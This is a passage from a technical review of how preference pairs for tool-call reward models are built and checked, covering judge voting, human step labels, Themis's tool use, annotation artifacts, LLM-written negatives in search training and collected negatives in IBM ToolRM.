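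Li, Tu and colleagues also found that choosing 30,000 pairs at random instead of by balanced sampling lowered accuracy by 4.63 points. Random sampling also reduced the average complexity of the tasks from 5.83 to 4.43, so the loss may come from easier questions as much as from poorer balance. Among datasets of 10,000 to 40,000 pairs, the one with 30,000 gave the best result. They attribute the decline beyond 30,000 to lower complexity, because the program picks the most complex tasks first and a larger dataset has to include simpler ones.

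Their early attempt to train on single scores, described in the first section, led to what they call "superficial overfitting". This could happen because the scoring rule allows only a few different scores, and the possible scores for a response depend largely on the number of calls and arguments. A model could learn which scores are common for a given kind of request without finding the error. Training on a choice between two responses to the same request removes much of that shortcut.

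### Votes among models

A pipeline can ask several models whether a supposed negative is really worse, instead of refining a rule. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a benchmark of process reward models, which score each step of a task instead of only the result. The benchmark has 984 pairs of a correct and an incorrect action. Many of the incorrect actions are ones a model took that differed from the reference action at the same step, and Li, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that some of these could be valid alternatives.

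In their remedy, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 each judge separately whether the action labelled correct is strictly better than the other.

- If all three agree that it is, the pair stays.
- If all three say that it isn't, the pair goes.
- If the vote is split, the pair is a borderline case, and people review a subset of these.

The word "strictly" matters because two equally good actions should fail the test. To check the procedure, Li, Yao and colleagues sampled 100 results at random and found that 96% agreed with human judgment. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be from 90% to 99%. They do not explain what happened to the split cases that nobody reviewed.

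Voting removes mistakes that the judges make independently. If each judge were wrong about 10% of pairs, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would be wrong together about one pair in a thousand. If they always made the same mistakes, the vote would be no better than a single judge. Many models do share some mistakes. For example, all seven judges that Ma and colleagues tested were too suspicious of default values.

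ToolPRMBench's own results are a further reason for caution. Li, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of the three models that had voted on the labels, on the finished benchmark, with the two actions in each pair in random order. On the pairs from BFCL, GPT-5 chose the labelled action 44.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 45.9% of the time, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. If most of those pairs had won a unanimous vote, both models should have scored far higher.

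Split votes could explain part of this. The wording of the question could explain more, because asking whether one action is better than another reveals which one is supposed to be correct. Such information easily sways judges. Ma and colleagues took notes that named the correct value of an argument, replaced it with a wrong value, and changed nothing else. On two benchmarks with real model errors, the judges' acceptance of the correct value fell by 15 to 57 points. To get an independent vote, a pipeline should therefore hide the labels and shuffle the answers, as Li, Yao and colleagues did in the test but apparently not in the vote.

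### Human review and steps that are neither right nor wrong

People can recognise a valid alternative that no rule anticipated, but they are slow. Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts needed about 11 minutes per task. At that rate, 30,000 items would take around 5,400 hours, though a pair of single calls should be quicker to read than a whole conversation. It is more practical to check a sample. Ma and colleagues had two annotators check 100 items from each of two datasets, and the annotators couldn't confirm the "wrong" label for 3% of one sample and 4% of the other.

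Human labels are also less certain when annotators judge whether a step was useful. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan et al., March 2026) contains 8,509 human labels for the steps in 1,000 attempts at tool-using tasks. A step gets +1 if it is correct and makes progress, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but achieves little, for example because a valid web address returns an error. Once an agent makes a mistake, later steps that depend on it also count as wrong until the agent corrects it or moves on to something unrelated.

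Two trained annotators labelled each attempt independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could consult labels from three strong models, but the final human labels matched those models' labels only 67% to 72% of the time. Fan and colleagues then tested 20 models and settings. The best agreed with the human labels on 81.6% of steps and found the first mistake, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of attempts.

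These results are much less encouraging than ToolPRMBench's 96%, but choosing the better of two actions is easier than giving every step in a long attempt one of three labels. Fan and colleagues found that models used the label "correct" too often and had particular trouble telling neutral, exploratory steps from errors. Only about 3% to 10% of steps were neutral, depending on the source and on whether the attempt succeeded, so neutral steps can't account for most of the disagreement.

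The human labels also show that the outcome of an attempt is a poor label for its individual steps. Between 26% and 64% of the steps in failed attempts were correct, depending on the source of the tasks, and a pipeline that treated every step of a failed attempt as a negative would mislabel all of them. A neutral step can still serve as the negative when paired with a step that clearly makes progress, because a preference pair only needs one answer to be better than the other. But there is no sound basis for pairing a reasonable search that found nothing with another that might also have found nothing.

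## Whether the reward model learns from evidence or from surface patterns

Confirming that an answer is wrong doesn't control what the reward model learns from it. If GPT-4 writes slightly vaguer sentences whenever it makes up a wrong answer, a reward model could rank the pairs by vagueness without calling a tool, even if every label is correct.

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI evaluators that use tools, describes their verdicts as based on evidence that a reader can look up rather than on a general impression. Li and colleagues trained a text-only reward model on the same pairs as Themis, so we can examine whether this holds for Themis.

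### What Themis gained from its tools

Both models started from Vicuna-7B, which is small and old by current standards, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. After training on all the tools together, Themis ranked 93.3% of TARA's test pairs correctly, while the text-only model ranked 75.6% correctly. The last column below gives the difference in number of pairs.

| Tool | Test pairs | Text-only model | Themis | Extra pairs Themis got right |
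|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 300 | 33.7% | 90.9% | 172 |
| Weather | 158 | 83.5% | 100% | 26 |
| Multi-Tools | 144 | 81.3% | 99.3% | 26 |
| Code | 189 | 88.4% | 99.5% | 21 |
| Calendar | 106 | 84.0% | 100% | 17 |
| Calculator | 154 | 94.2% | 98.1% | 6 |
| WikiSearch | 284 | 92.6% | 93.3% | 2 |
| Google Search | 134 | 72.4% | 64.9% | −10 |
| All | 1,469 | 75.6% | 93.3% | 260 |

Translator accounts for about two thirds of the gain, and the text-only model scored well below chance on it. Without the Translator pairs, Themis's lead over the text-only model shrinks from 17.7 points to 7.5 (93.9% against 86.4%). Weighting the tools by their share of the training set gives a similar lead of 7.4 points (85.9% against 78.5%). On Wikipedia questions, which make up 40% of the training set, the tool made almost no difference.

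The results of switching off parts of the training objective also depend heavily on one group of questions, Multi-Tools. When Themis was not trained to predict observations, it ranked about 35 fewer pairs correctly overall, and Multi-Tools accounts for all of that loss. When it was not trained to write rationales, it ranked about 59 fewer pairs correctly, 44 of them in Multi-Tools. Its Multi-Tools accuracy fell to 73.5% in the first experiment and 68.7% in the second, below the text-only model's 81.3%. On the single lookups of Calendar and Weather, it stayed above 99% in both. Writing out the steps therefore seems to matter most when one tool call depends on the result of another.

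A larger Themis, built on Vicuna-33B, reached 95.2%. When Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, its score fell to 82.6%.

Themis also scored every option in TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions used to measure how truthful a model is. With the highest-scored option counted as its answer, Themis got 36.8% right, compared with 29.5% for Gopher, a model forty times its size. The text-only model also beat Gopher, with 30.7%, so the tools account for at most the 6-point difference between the text-only model and Themis, or about 50 questions.

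Finally, Li and colleagues used each reward model to train Vicuna-7B by reinforcement learning. People compared the resulting answers to 200 prompts in four areas, and the paper reports an average win rate of 32% for the version trained with Themis. The figure also appears as "+32%", so it could mean either the share of comparisons won or the lead over the other version. Because the comparison allowed ties, the Themis version could have won only 32% of comparisons and still won more than the other version.

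One printed example shows the intended improvement. Marcus's car has 1,728 miles on it, and he uses two 20-gallon tanks of fuel at 30 miles per gallon. The version trained with Themis correctly adds 1,200 miles and gets 2,928. The other version also calculates 1,200 miles but then divides by 30, miscalculates the result as 400, and ends with 2,128.

### Changing the evidence

Changing an observation is a direct way to test whether a reward model uses it. Li and colleagues took pairs that Themis had ranked correctly and altered what the tool returned. In their example, the observation and the correct answer to a question about the weather in New York on 24 June 2023 were both "Sunny". Changing the observation to "Raining" made that answer wrong. They report that accuracy fell only marginally and conclude that Themis's judgements follow the observations.

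This is the right kind of test, but the paper doesn't report the size of the decrease, the number of pairs, or which tools they came from. It also doesn't make clear what happened to the other answer in each pair. If that answer was "Cloudy", both answers would contradict the new observation and neither ranking would be correct. Weather is also an easy case, because Themis learned nothing in training that could conflict with the tool's output. A false search result about the capital of Australia would be a more informative test.

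Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues praise Themis for reaching sound verdicts when a tool fails or returns something irrelevant. Both behaviours are desirable, but they are in tension, and only a count across many altered observations could show how Themis balances them.

Ma and colleagues ran a similar test on four current judges of tool calls. In each of 257 requests, they moved one argument's value from the request into the result of an earlier call. That result listed eight entries, one of them correct. In one version, the correct entry came second, where the judge could see it. In the other, it came last, after the judge's input was cut off. A wrong entry was visible in both versions.

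AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a correct value above a wrong one, and guessing gives 50%. With the correct entry visible, the four judges had AUROCs between 92% and 99.9%. With it hidden, their AUROCs were between 40% and 49%. When the correct value was compared only with the visible wrong entry, the range was 27% to 40%, so the judges usually scored the visible wrong value above the hidden correct one. Three of the judges were also tested with the full text restored, and their AUROCs were again above 98%.

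These judges respond to the evidence, but they also accept evidence that merely repeats the proposed value. Ma and colleagues took 59 wrong values that appeared somewhere in the conversation and showed the judges the surrounding text. Three judges accepted between 28 and 49 of them, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only 2. A reward model that passes the altered-observation test may therefore still accept a value because it appears in the text, even when the text gives no reason to choose it.

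### What a model without tools could predict

The text-only model can also be used to test the dataset. If it ranks pairs correctly on questions it cannot answer, something in the text reveals the label. Li and colleagues published its accuracy only as a baseline for Themis. The analysis below is not theirs, but it uses their results from models trained on one tool at a time and regroups them by the origin of the wrong answers. BERT-Large is a much smaller text-only model, with 340 million parameters.

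| Origin of the negative | Tool | BERT-Large, text only | Vicuna-7B, text only | Themis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 wrote it | Calculator | 88.3% | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| | WikiSearch | 82.8% | 93.3% | 95.1% |
| | Translator | 24.3% | 34.3% | 88.4% |
| A rule altered the positive | Weather | 71.5% | 86.1% | 100% |
| | Calendar | 63.2% | 80.9% | 100% |
| | Multi-Tools | 78.5% | 79.2% | 99.3% |
| A model wrote code that failed its tests | Code | 66.7% | 85.2% | 99.5% |
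| People ranked it lower | Google Search | 68.7% | 65.1% | 76.1% |

Weather is the clearest case. The questions are about particular days in June 2023, and Vicuna could not have known the weather on those days from its earlier training. By guessing, it would have ranked about 79 of the 158 test pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of 6.3 (√(158 × 0.5 × 0.5)). It ranked 136 correctly, nine standard deviations above chance. The pairs come from templates and aren't fully independent, so the result is less improbable than that figure implies, but luck is still not a plausible explanation.

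There are at least three better ones:

- **Shared cities and dates.** The training and test questions combine the same lists. A model that has seen the temperature in Bangalore on 21 June can make a good guess about 22 June.
- **Implausible values.** Li and colleagues don't describe the rule that altered the answers. If it could produce a humidity of 110% or a heatwave in Sydney in June, when it is winter there, common sense would be enough to reject the answer.
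- **Number format.** The weather service may report wind speed to one decimal place, while the rule produces whole numbers.

Only the last of these is strictly a surface pattern, since the others involve some knowledge of the weather. But all three would let a reward model succeed without reading the observation, and none would help much with a new city in another season. Anyone with the dataset could separate them. Keeping some cities and dates out of the training set would remove the first, and using a real reading from another day as the wrong answer would remove the other two.

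Results for the other tools are harder to interpret because a text-only model can solve some of the tasks without relying on surface patterns. It may know how to calculate a weekday, and it probably helped that Vicuna knew many of the facts in WikiSearch. In Calculator, mistakes can be visible in the text, as in "60 − 24 = 34". But BERT-Large ranked 88% of the Calculator pairs correctly, and 94% after training on all the tools, and it seems unlikely that such a small model was redoing the arithmetic. In Code, the positives are reference solutions from the benchmarks and StarCoderBase wrote the negatives, so a model could learn to spot bugs or just to recognise StarCoderBase's style.

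Google Search is the only group in which the same process produced both the positive and the negative answers, and Vicuna's text-only score is lower there than on any other group except Translator. That fits the idea that differences between sources make the other groups easier, but BERT-Large did worse on Calendar and Code than on Google Search. Another explanation for Vicuna's low score is that people disagree about long answers, which limits how well any model can predict their rankings. Themis reached only 76% on the Google Search pairs.

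The Translator results are the strangest. Vicuna ranked 103 of 300 pairs correctly, five standard deviations below chance, and BERT-Large ranked 73 correctly, nine below. A model that had learned nothing would score about 50%. One that does reliably worse must have learned a feature that pointed to the right answer in the training set and to the wrong one in the test set. For example, GPT-4's wrong answers could have been longer than the correct ones in one set and shorter in the other. Li and colleagues don't comment on this. Swapped labels in the test set are an unlikely cause, because Themis would then have scored badly too.

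Li and colleagues found something similar outside TARA when they tested the models on a small sample from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot replies. Without any training on that data, the text-only model agreed with people 35.8% of the time and Themis 55.0%. The paper gives the sample size as 150 pairs, but nearly all its percentages fit 120 pairs and several don't fit 150. With 120 pairs, the text-only model was about three standard deviations below chance and Themis about one above. The text-only model therefore seems to have learned something that made its choices worse on this data, and it isn't clear that Themis learned anything that helped.

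In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues added 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs and 13,700 WebGPT pairs to the training data. Themis then scored 77.6% on HH-RLHF, and the text-only model scored 72.3%. This is better evidence that Themis's design helps beyond TARA, although both models had been trained on many similar examples.

### Annotation artifacts

Researchers have used this kind of probe since at least 2018, when several groups applied it to natural language inference. In that task, a model reads a sentence (the premise) and decides whether a second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, the best-known dataset for this task, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

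Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-counting classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to judge whether each hypothesis followed. It still predicted the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label.

The workers had taken shortcuts. To contradict a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock, one wrote that she is *not* taking money for them. Words such as "nobody" and "never" became signs of contradiction. So did "cat", probably because so many premises described pictures of dogs. To write a sentence that might or might not be true, workers often added a purpose, such as the woman wanting to provide for her family, which made those sentences longer. Gururangan and colleagues used the term "annotation artifacts"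 for such surface patterns, which arise from the way people carry out a writing task.

They then divided the test set into sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly and sentences that it had not. The best model they tested that also saw the premises scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Its overall score of 86.5% therefore overstated its ability to reason from the premise. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), which ran a similar test, argued that a label in this task should depend on both sentences. For a reward model like Themis, the label should likewise depend on the observation as well as the answer.

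*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) found examples on which models that weren't shown the premise failed and models that were shown it mostly succeeded. If a model scores well without the evidence, the full model might be ignoring the evidence too, but the score doesn't prove that it is. For example, the text-only model got 22 Weather pairs wrong and Themis got none wrong, so Themis must have used its tool on at least some of them.

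*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) warns that a dataset can contain surface patterns even when a model given only part of the input scores poorly, because some patterns are visible only in the full input. For example, if wrong answers tended to repeat more words from the question than correct ones did, a model that saw only the answers would miss that pattern.

### A controlled experiment in document search

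TARA can't show how much harm such patterns do, because its test pairs come from the same sources as its training pairs. The best controlled evidence comes from document search. Zhang and colleagues' CausalNeg method breaks one requirement of a query at a time. They also studied how training on real and written negatives together affects a model.

A search model turns a query and a passage into lists of numbers and measures their similarity. In training, it sees a query with one relevant passage and several irrelevant ones, and minimises this loss:

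```
loss = −log [ exp(s+ / 0.05) / ( exp(s+ / 0.05) + sum of exp(s− / 0.05) ) ]
```

Here s+ is the query's similarity to the relevant passage, and s− is its similarity to an irrelevant one. With a single irrelevant passage, this is the reward-model loss from the first section with the similarity scores multiplied by 20.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on about 10,000 queries from each of four datasets. The mined negatives were real passages that a keyword search ranked highly but that were not marked as relevant. For the written negatives, they gave a language model the query and the relevant passage and asked it for a passage that looked relevant but wasn't. The scores are NDCG@10, which measures how high the relevant passages rank in the first ten results, on a scale from 0 to 100.

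| Negatives for each query | mMARCO-zh | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 random | 66.5 | 54.5 | 76.7 | 53.6 | 62.8 |
| 15 mined | 68.8 | 55.9 | 77.2 | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Written only, up to 15 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
| 15 mined and 3 written | 69.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 | 53.2 | 63.1 |
| 15 mined and 3 from CausalNeg, with the training fix | 71.8 | 57.2 | 78.2 | 59.0 | 66.6 |

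Adding three LLM-written negatives to fifteen mined ones lowered the score on three of the four datasets and cancelled most of the benefit of mining. The model performed very badly when trained on LLM-written negatives alone. It probably learned to prefer real passages to LLM-written ones, which doesn't help it choose among passages in a search collection, where all of them are real. Better-written negatives helped only a little, as training on CausalNeg's passages alone gave an average score of 11.5.

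To find the cause of the problem, Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 queries and their passages through an existing search model and grouped those with similar representations. About 24% of the written negatives fell into groups containing only written negatives, whereas the queries, relevant passages and mined negatives formed no such groups of their own. When they repeated the writing three times, 1,085 queries had a written negative in such a group at least once, but only 281 did every time. The problem therefore comes mainly from chance in the writing rather than from particular queries.

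They then tracked the training itself. This loss weights each negative according to its similarity to the query, and a higher weight means a stronger effect on the model. A passage with a similarity 0.1 lower than another's has about one seventh of its weight. The table compares the written negatives with the mined ones during training.

| Training step | Weight of a written negative, relative to a mined one | Gradient alignment with the relevant passage | Gradient size, relative to mined negatives |
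|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.34 | | |
| 10 | 1.10 | −0.73 | 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.25 | −0.53 | 1.22 |
| 80 | 0.005 | −0.24 | 1.42 |

At the start, the written negatives were slightly more influential than the mined ones. By step 80, their weight was about 200 times smaller, which corresponds to a similarity gap of roughly 0.27. By then the model rejected the written negatives easily but still had difficulty with the mined ones.

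Zhang and colleagues use the last two columns to explain why the written negatives did harm rather than just wasting effort. A gradient is the direction in which training changes the model. At first, the written negatives' gradient was nearly opposite to the relevant passage's, as it should be when the loss pulls the relevant passage towards the query and pushes the negatives away. Later, its direction was less related to that of the relevant passage's gradient, but it did not shrink relative to the mined negatives' gradient. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to detect the source of a passage instead of its relevance.

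The collapse in weight is more convincing than this explanation, because a change of direction doesn't show that the new direction is related to the source. The gradient also stayed large, which is puzzling because a negative with almost no weight should have almost no effect under this loss. This table gives a relative weight of 1.10 at step 10, which conflicts with the 0.008 that a later passage gives at checkpoint 10 for what appears to be the same mixture. The lower search scores, however, don't depend on any of this.

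### The proposed fix

CausalNeg's more careful writing reduced the share of written negatives in groups of their own from 24% to 3%. Zhang and colleagues also added a term to the loss to stop the model from rejecting written passages by their source:

```
extra loss = − (entropy of the written negatives' weights)
             + (their combined weight − 3/18)²
```

The second part keeps the combined weight of the three written negatives close to 3/18, their share of the eighteen negatives. The paper describes the first part as spreading the written negatives over a wide range of similarities. As written, it does the opposite within each query, because the entropy of three weights is highest when all three are equal. Together, the two parts keep each written negative close to the average weight of all eighteen. That would prevent the collapse in weight, which may be why the method works.

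On TriviaQA, they tested the improved writing and the extra loss separately:

| Training | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Mined negatives only | 56.8 |
| Plain written negatives added | 53.2 |
| Plain written negatives and the extra loss | 57.1 |
| CausalNeg's negatives | 57.6 |
| CausalNeg's negatives and the extra loss | 59.0 |

Either change alone undid the damage, but both were needed for a clear benefit. The score rose to 60.7 with ten written negatives per query instead of three. All the experiments used one small model, and Zhang and colleagues caution that other writing models may leave different traces.

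### What carries over to preference pairs

Written negatives can become easy for a reward model in the same way, since its loss also stops changing the model once it has separated the two answers. A reward model is probably more likely to learn to judge by source than the model in the search experiment was. In that experiment, a real passage could be relevant or irrelevant, so recognising real text only partly solved the task. In most TARA pairs, the positive and the negative come from different sources, so a model can get all of those pairs right by recognising the source alone.

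The damage could also be harder to notice in a reward model than in a search model. A search model is tested on ranking real passages, so it scores badly if it has learned to prefer real text. A reward model's test pairs usually come from the same pipeline as its training pairs, so the pattern helps it on the test too. The pattern stops helping when the reward model is put to use and one language model writes all the candidate answers.

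A reward model is better able than a search model to find the actual error, because it reads the question and the answer together, whereas a search model reduces each to a list of numbers before comparing them. The training fix for search models does not transfer directly, because it needs a set of real negatives for the same question, and TARA has only one per question. A pipeline could supply more by collecting wrong answers from several models.

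Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, used direct preference optimisation to train six models to refuse harmful requests. In one version of the preference pairs, GPT-4o wrote the preferred answer and the model in training wrote the rejected one. In another, the model in training wrote several answers, and a reward model chose the best and worst as the pair.

When models trained with GPT-4o's answers, the training loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the positives from the negatives by a wide margin. Yet these models remained much easier to trick into giving harmful answers than models trained only on their own answers. Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to tell the two styles apart. The source of the answers made almost no difference on general tests of knowledge and common sense.

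The comparison is imperfect because nobody checked that GPT-4o's answer was the safer one in each pair, whereas a reward model had ranked the self-written answers. Models may also learn better from text that resembles their own, whether or not there is a shortcut. The rapid fall in the loss is still a useful warning sign, and a developer can look for it without extra work.

The largest current dataset of tool-call pairs, TOUMAII, uses the same arrangement. All its positives come from an existing collection of successful conversations, and Pötzsch and colleagues generated all the negatives with six small models of 350 million to a few billion parameters. Tool calls leave less room for style than prose does, but small habits remain. In one pair, both calls request the price of Bitcoin, and the only difference is whether the currency is written "usd" or "USD". The difference could be a real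 error if the service is case-sensitive. If a small model often capitalises currencies, the capitals are also a way to recognise that model.

Pötzsch and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on samples of these pairs. On a benchmark category built from real users' requests, its accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 76.5% before training and 75.2% after training on IBM ToolRM's data. The pairs were evidently not harmful in the way that Zhang and colleagues' written negatives were. But this model makes tool calls, and half of its training objective was to imitate the correct ones. Pötzsch and colleagues don't report how well a classifier could tell positives from negatives without access to the request.

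### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to match the format of the two answers, as Li and colleagues did for TARA. The text-only model's results on Calculator and WikiSearch came after this step, so matching the format had not removed whatever the model was using. A program can correct differences that someone has thought of, but not a language model's tendency to be vague or to choose certain kinds of wrong fact.

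Having one model write both answers removes differences between authors, but the model may still write differently when asked for something false. Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested this in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* by repeating part of the SNLI project with language models in place of the paid workers. Each model received the workers' instructions and wrote all three kinds of sentence. Proebsting and Poliak then trained a classifier on each set of sentences, again without the premises.

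| Author of the sentences | Accuracy without the premise |
|---|---|
| People | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 96% |

The models' sentences were more predictable than people's. GPT-4 very often wrote contradictions that put someone in the water, and more than 10,000 of its contradictions contain the phrase "swimming in a pool". Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample, so the repetition wasn't a sign of careless labelling. The results are for 2023 models given a single short instruction, and newer models might be more varied. But the results rule out the assumption that a single author is enough.

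It is safer to generate both answers with the same instruction and decide afterwards which is better. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that handles images and text, cites several studies in which reward models trained on deliberately inserted errors learned the patterns that separate edited answers from originals. The model's developers instead sampled several answers to each prompt and had existing models compare them with the known solution.

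This approach removes the difference in instructions, but other patterns can remain. For example, a model's correct solutions may be shorter than its wrong ones because it writes more when it can't solve the problem. A reward model will learn this pattern even though a short answer can be wrong. Coman and colleagues went further by balancing how often each model's answers appeared on either side, and their reward models performed almost at chance when trained without the documents.

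Gururangan and colleagues warn against deleting the pairs that a text-only model gets right. Removing every contradiction that contains "no", for example, would leave the word mostly in the other two classes and make it a sign that a sentence is *not* a contradiction. Deletion also removes sound examples, such as those that teach a model that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the patterns across the labels instead. For TARA, that would mean adding pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the correct answer and the wrong one came from another source.

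Another option is to leave the data alone and change the training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) starts with a model that reads only the hypothesis. Product-of-experts training multiplies such a model's probabilities with those of the main model, so that the main model has little to gain from patterns the first one has already found. For a reward model, this would amount to adding two score gaps:

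```
loss = −log sigmoid( gap from the reward model + gap from the text-only model )
```

Suppose the text-only model scores the right answer in a pair 2.2 points above the wrong one. That pair's weight in the reward model's updates then starts at 0.10 instead of 0.50, so the reward model learns mostly from pairs that the text-only model doesn't separate well. The developer discards the text-only model after training. The drawback is that some of what the text-only model learns is legitimate. If it recognises a wrong answer by subtracting 24 from 60, the reward model gets less training signal for learning to subtract.

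A developer can test the finished reward model by removing part of its input. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with reward models for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a reward model chose the best. This raised average accuracy on four tests from 64.4% to 66.5%. When they showed the reward model the solutions without the problem, accuracy was 66.1%, so most of the benefit remained.

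The reward model does take the problem into account. When Xu, Dong and colleagues changed the numbers in the problem, the scores moved far more than when they deleted the problem, evidently because the solution no longer matched. Solutions to mathematics problems also tend to repeat the important facts, so deleting the problem removes less information than it appears to. Replacing evidence with something false is therefore a more sensitive test than removing it.

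In this test, a tester who deletes or changes the observation for a model like Themis can't keep the old rationale, because it already states the verdict. The tester has to change the observation and have the model write a new rationale before it gives a score. The most informative pairs would be those in which the false observation contradicts something the model learned in training, with results counted separately for each tool.

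## Mistakes written on request and mistakes models make

A pipeline that samples several answers under one instruction and sorts them afterwards never has to ask for a mistake. IBM ToolRM and Qwen ToolRM both learned from collected negatives of this kind. The usual case for preferring them to written negatives has three steps:

1. In use, a reward model judges answers from models that are trying to be right.
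2. Mistakes written on request differ from the mistakes those models make.
3. So a reward model trained on written mistakes will be worse at catching real ones.

The third step matters most to anyone building a dataset, and it has the weakest evidence behind it.

### Whose mistakes a reward model has to judge

Real model outputs can come from many different models, as they do in IBM ToolRM. Agarwal and colleagues started from three public datasets that already contained correct responses. APIGen supplied single requests, Schema-Guided Dialogue supplied longer conversations, and a third set supplied requests that the model lacks the information to fulfil. They gave these requests and conversations to 11 open models from the Granite, Qwen2.5, Mistral and SmolLM2 families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A program discarded every output that matched the dataset's answer exactly and kept the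 rest as wrong. Pairing each correct response with one wrong output produced 180,000 pairs: 85,000 from single requests, 85,000 from conversations and 10,000 from the third set.

The models might have seen these public datasets in their own training and simply repeated the correct calls from memory. To prevent this, Agarwal and colleagues replaced the names of tools and arguments with random strings and changed the order of the fields. The weather tool from the first section might look like this:

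```
original:   get_weather_forecast(city, days)
scrambled:  qx7_lomr(t_91, b3)
```

The task is the same, but the model now has to work out what each tool does from its description. This makes the mistakes a little less natural than the word "collected" suggests, because tool names are usually informative and a model that can't rely on them probably confuses tools more often than it would in ordinary use. The exact-match rule also counts a call as wrong if it adds a harmless default value, a weakness discussed in the section on checking.

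Agarwal and colleagues built their benchmark, FC-RewardBench, in much the same way. It has 1,500 pairs. The requests and correct calls come from the single-turn part of BFCL, and the wrong calls come from a pool of 25 models.

| Error in the wrong call | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong argument value | 650 | 43% |
| Wrong tool name | 403 | 27% |
| Wrong number of calls | 245 | 16% |
| Missing optional argument | 78 | 5% |
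| Missing required argument | 45 | 3% |
| Wrong argument type | 43 | 3% |
| Unexpected argument | 21 | 1% |
| Wrong output format | 15 | 1% |

The two larger versions of IBM ToolRM, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, scored higher on FC-RewardBench than every other model compared, including six general-purpose language models with up to 685 billion parameters, all of which scored above 80%. Across eleven reward models, benchmark scores also correlated with the accuracy of the answers each model picked from 32 attempts, with an average correlation of 0.84. However, three of the eleven were versions of IBM ToolRM, and a cluster of three high scorers can raise a correlation substantially.

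The benchmark also favours IBM ToolRM in a less obvious way, because most of the wrong calls come from models that also supplied mistakes for its training. By the paper's counts, these models made 1,088 of the 1,500 wrong calls, although the requests were new. One very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, made 687 of the 1,500. Weak models dominate because they make more mistakes for the pipeline to collect.

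In use, IBM ToolRM has to judge other models. The large gain for Qwen3-0.6B described in the first section took that model to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that Qwen3-32B reached with a single answer. The results on BFCL's multi-turn tasks were much less consistent:

| Model making the calls | Single answer | Best of 32, chosen by IBM ToolRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10.3% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.4% | 31.5% |
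| Qwen3-32B | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| xLAM-2-1B | 35.1% | 34.3% |
| xLAM-2-8B | 67.0% | 61.6% |
| xLAM-2-32B | 65.3% | 63.3% |

The 14-billion-parameter IBM ToolRM improved the results of all five Qwen3 models that Agarwal and colleagues tested on these tasks. It worsened the results of all four xLAM-2 models, which Salesforce trained specifically to call tools. IBM ToolRM's training data contained no mistakes from either family, but it did contain mistakes from Qwen3's predecessor. In long conversations, xLAM-2 may make kinds of mistakes that were missing from that data. Another possible explanation is that the single answer was the model's most likely one, while the 32 attempts were random samples and may have been worse on average. IBM ToolRM did improve xLAM-2's results on single requests, so the model family alone doesn't explain the worse results.

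Collected negatives also include few or no examples of a mistake when the requests that prompt it are rare or missing. Agarwal and colleagues counted Qwen3-1.7B's errors on single requests before and after IBM ToolRM selected among its answers. The total fell from 742 to 573, and wrong argument values fell from 321 to 231. But unwarranted tool calls, made when no call was appropriate, rose from 185 to 210. Fewer than 6% of the training pairs came from the dataset meant to cover such requests.

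The data-filtering experiment from the first section, in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did best after training on the examples that IBM ToolRM scored highest, needs a similar qualification. Splitting the six tests into two groups shows where the differences came from:

| Training examples | API-Bank, average of two levels | Average of the other four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 47.5% |
| All 16,000 | 60.5% | 61.3% |
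| Random half | 52.0% | 61.7% |
| Highest-scoring half | 65.0% | 61.3% |

On four of the tests, choosing examples by score was no better than choosing them at random. On API-Bank, fine-tuning made Llama worse, but the decline was smallest with the highest-scoring half of the examples. Choosing by score is useful, but its benefit is narrower than the overall averages suggest.

Agarwal and colleagues did not train a reward model on written negatives for comparison. Their results show that collected negatives work, at least for single requests, but not that they work better than written ones.

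### What sets a written mistake apart

A wrong action in ToolPRMBench illustrates the second step of the argument. A user asks an agent to find the files with "test" in their names and copy the images and text files among them into a backup folder. The agent calls `cp` with the files' full paths, which would work on an ordinary command line. But the tool in this task only accepts names from the current folder, so the agent should have changed folders first. The agent seems to have used `cp` the way it works on real computers. A language model asked to write a wrong call would probably have changed a file name or the destination instead.

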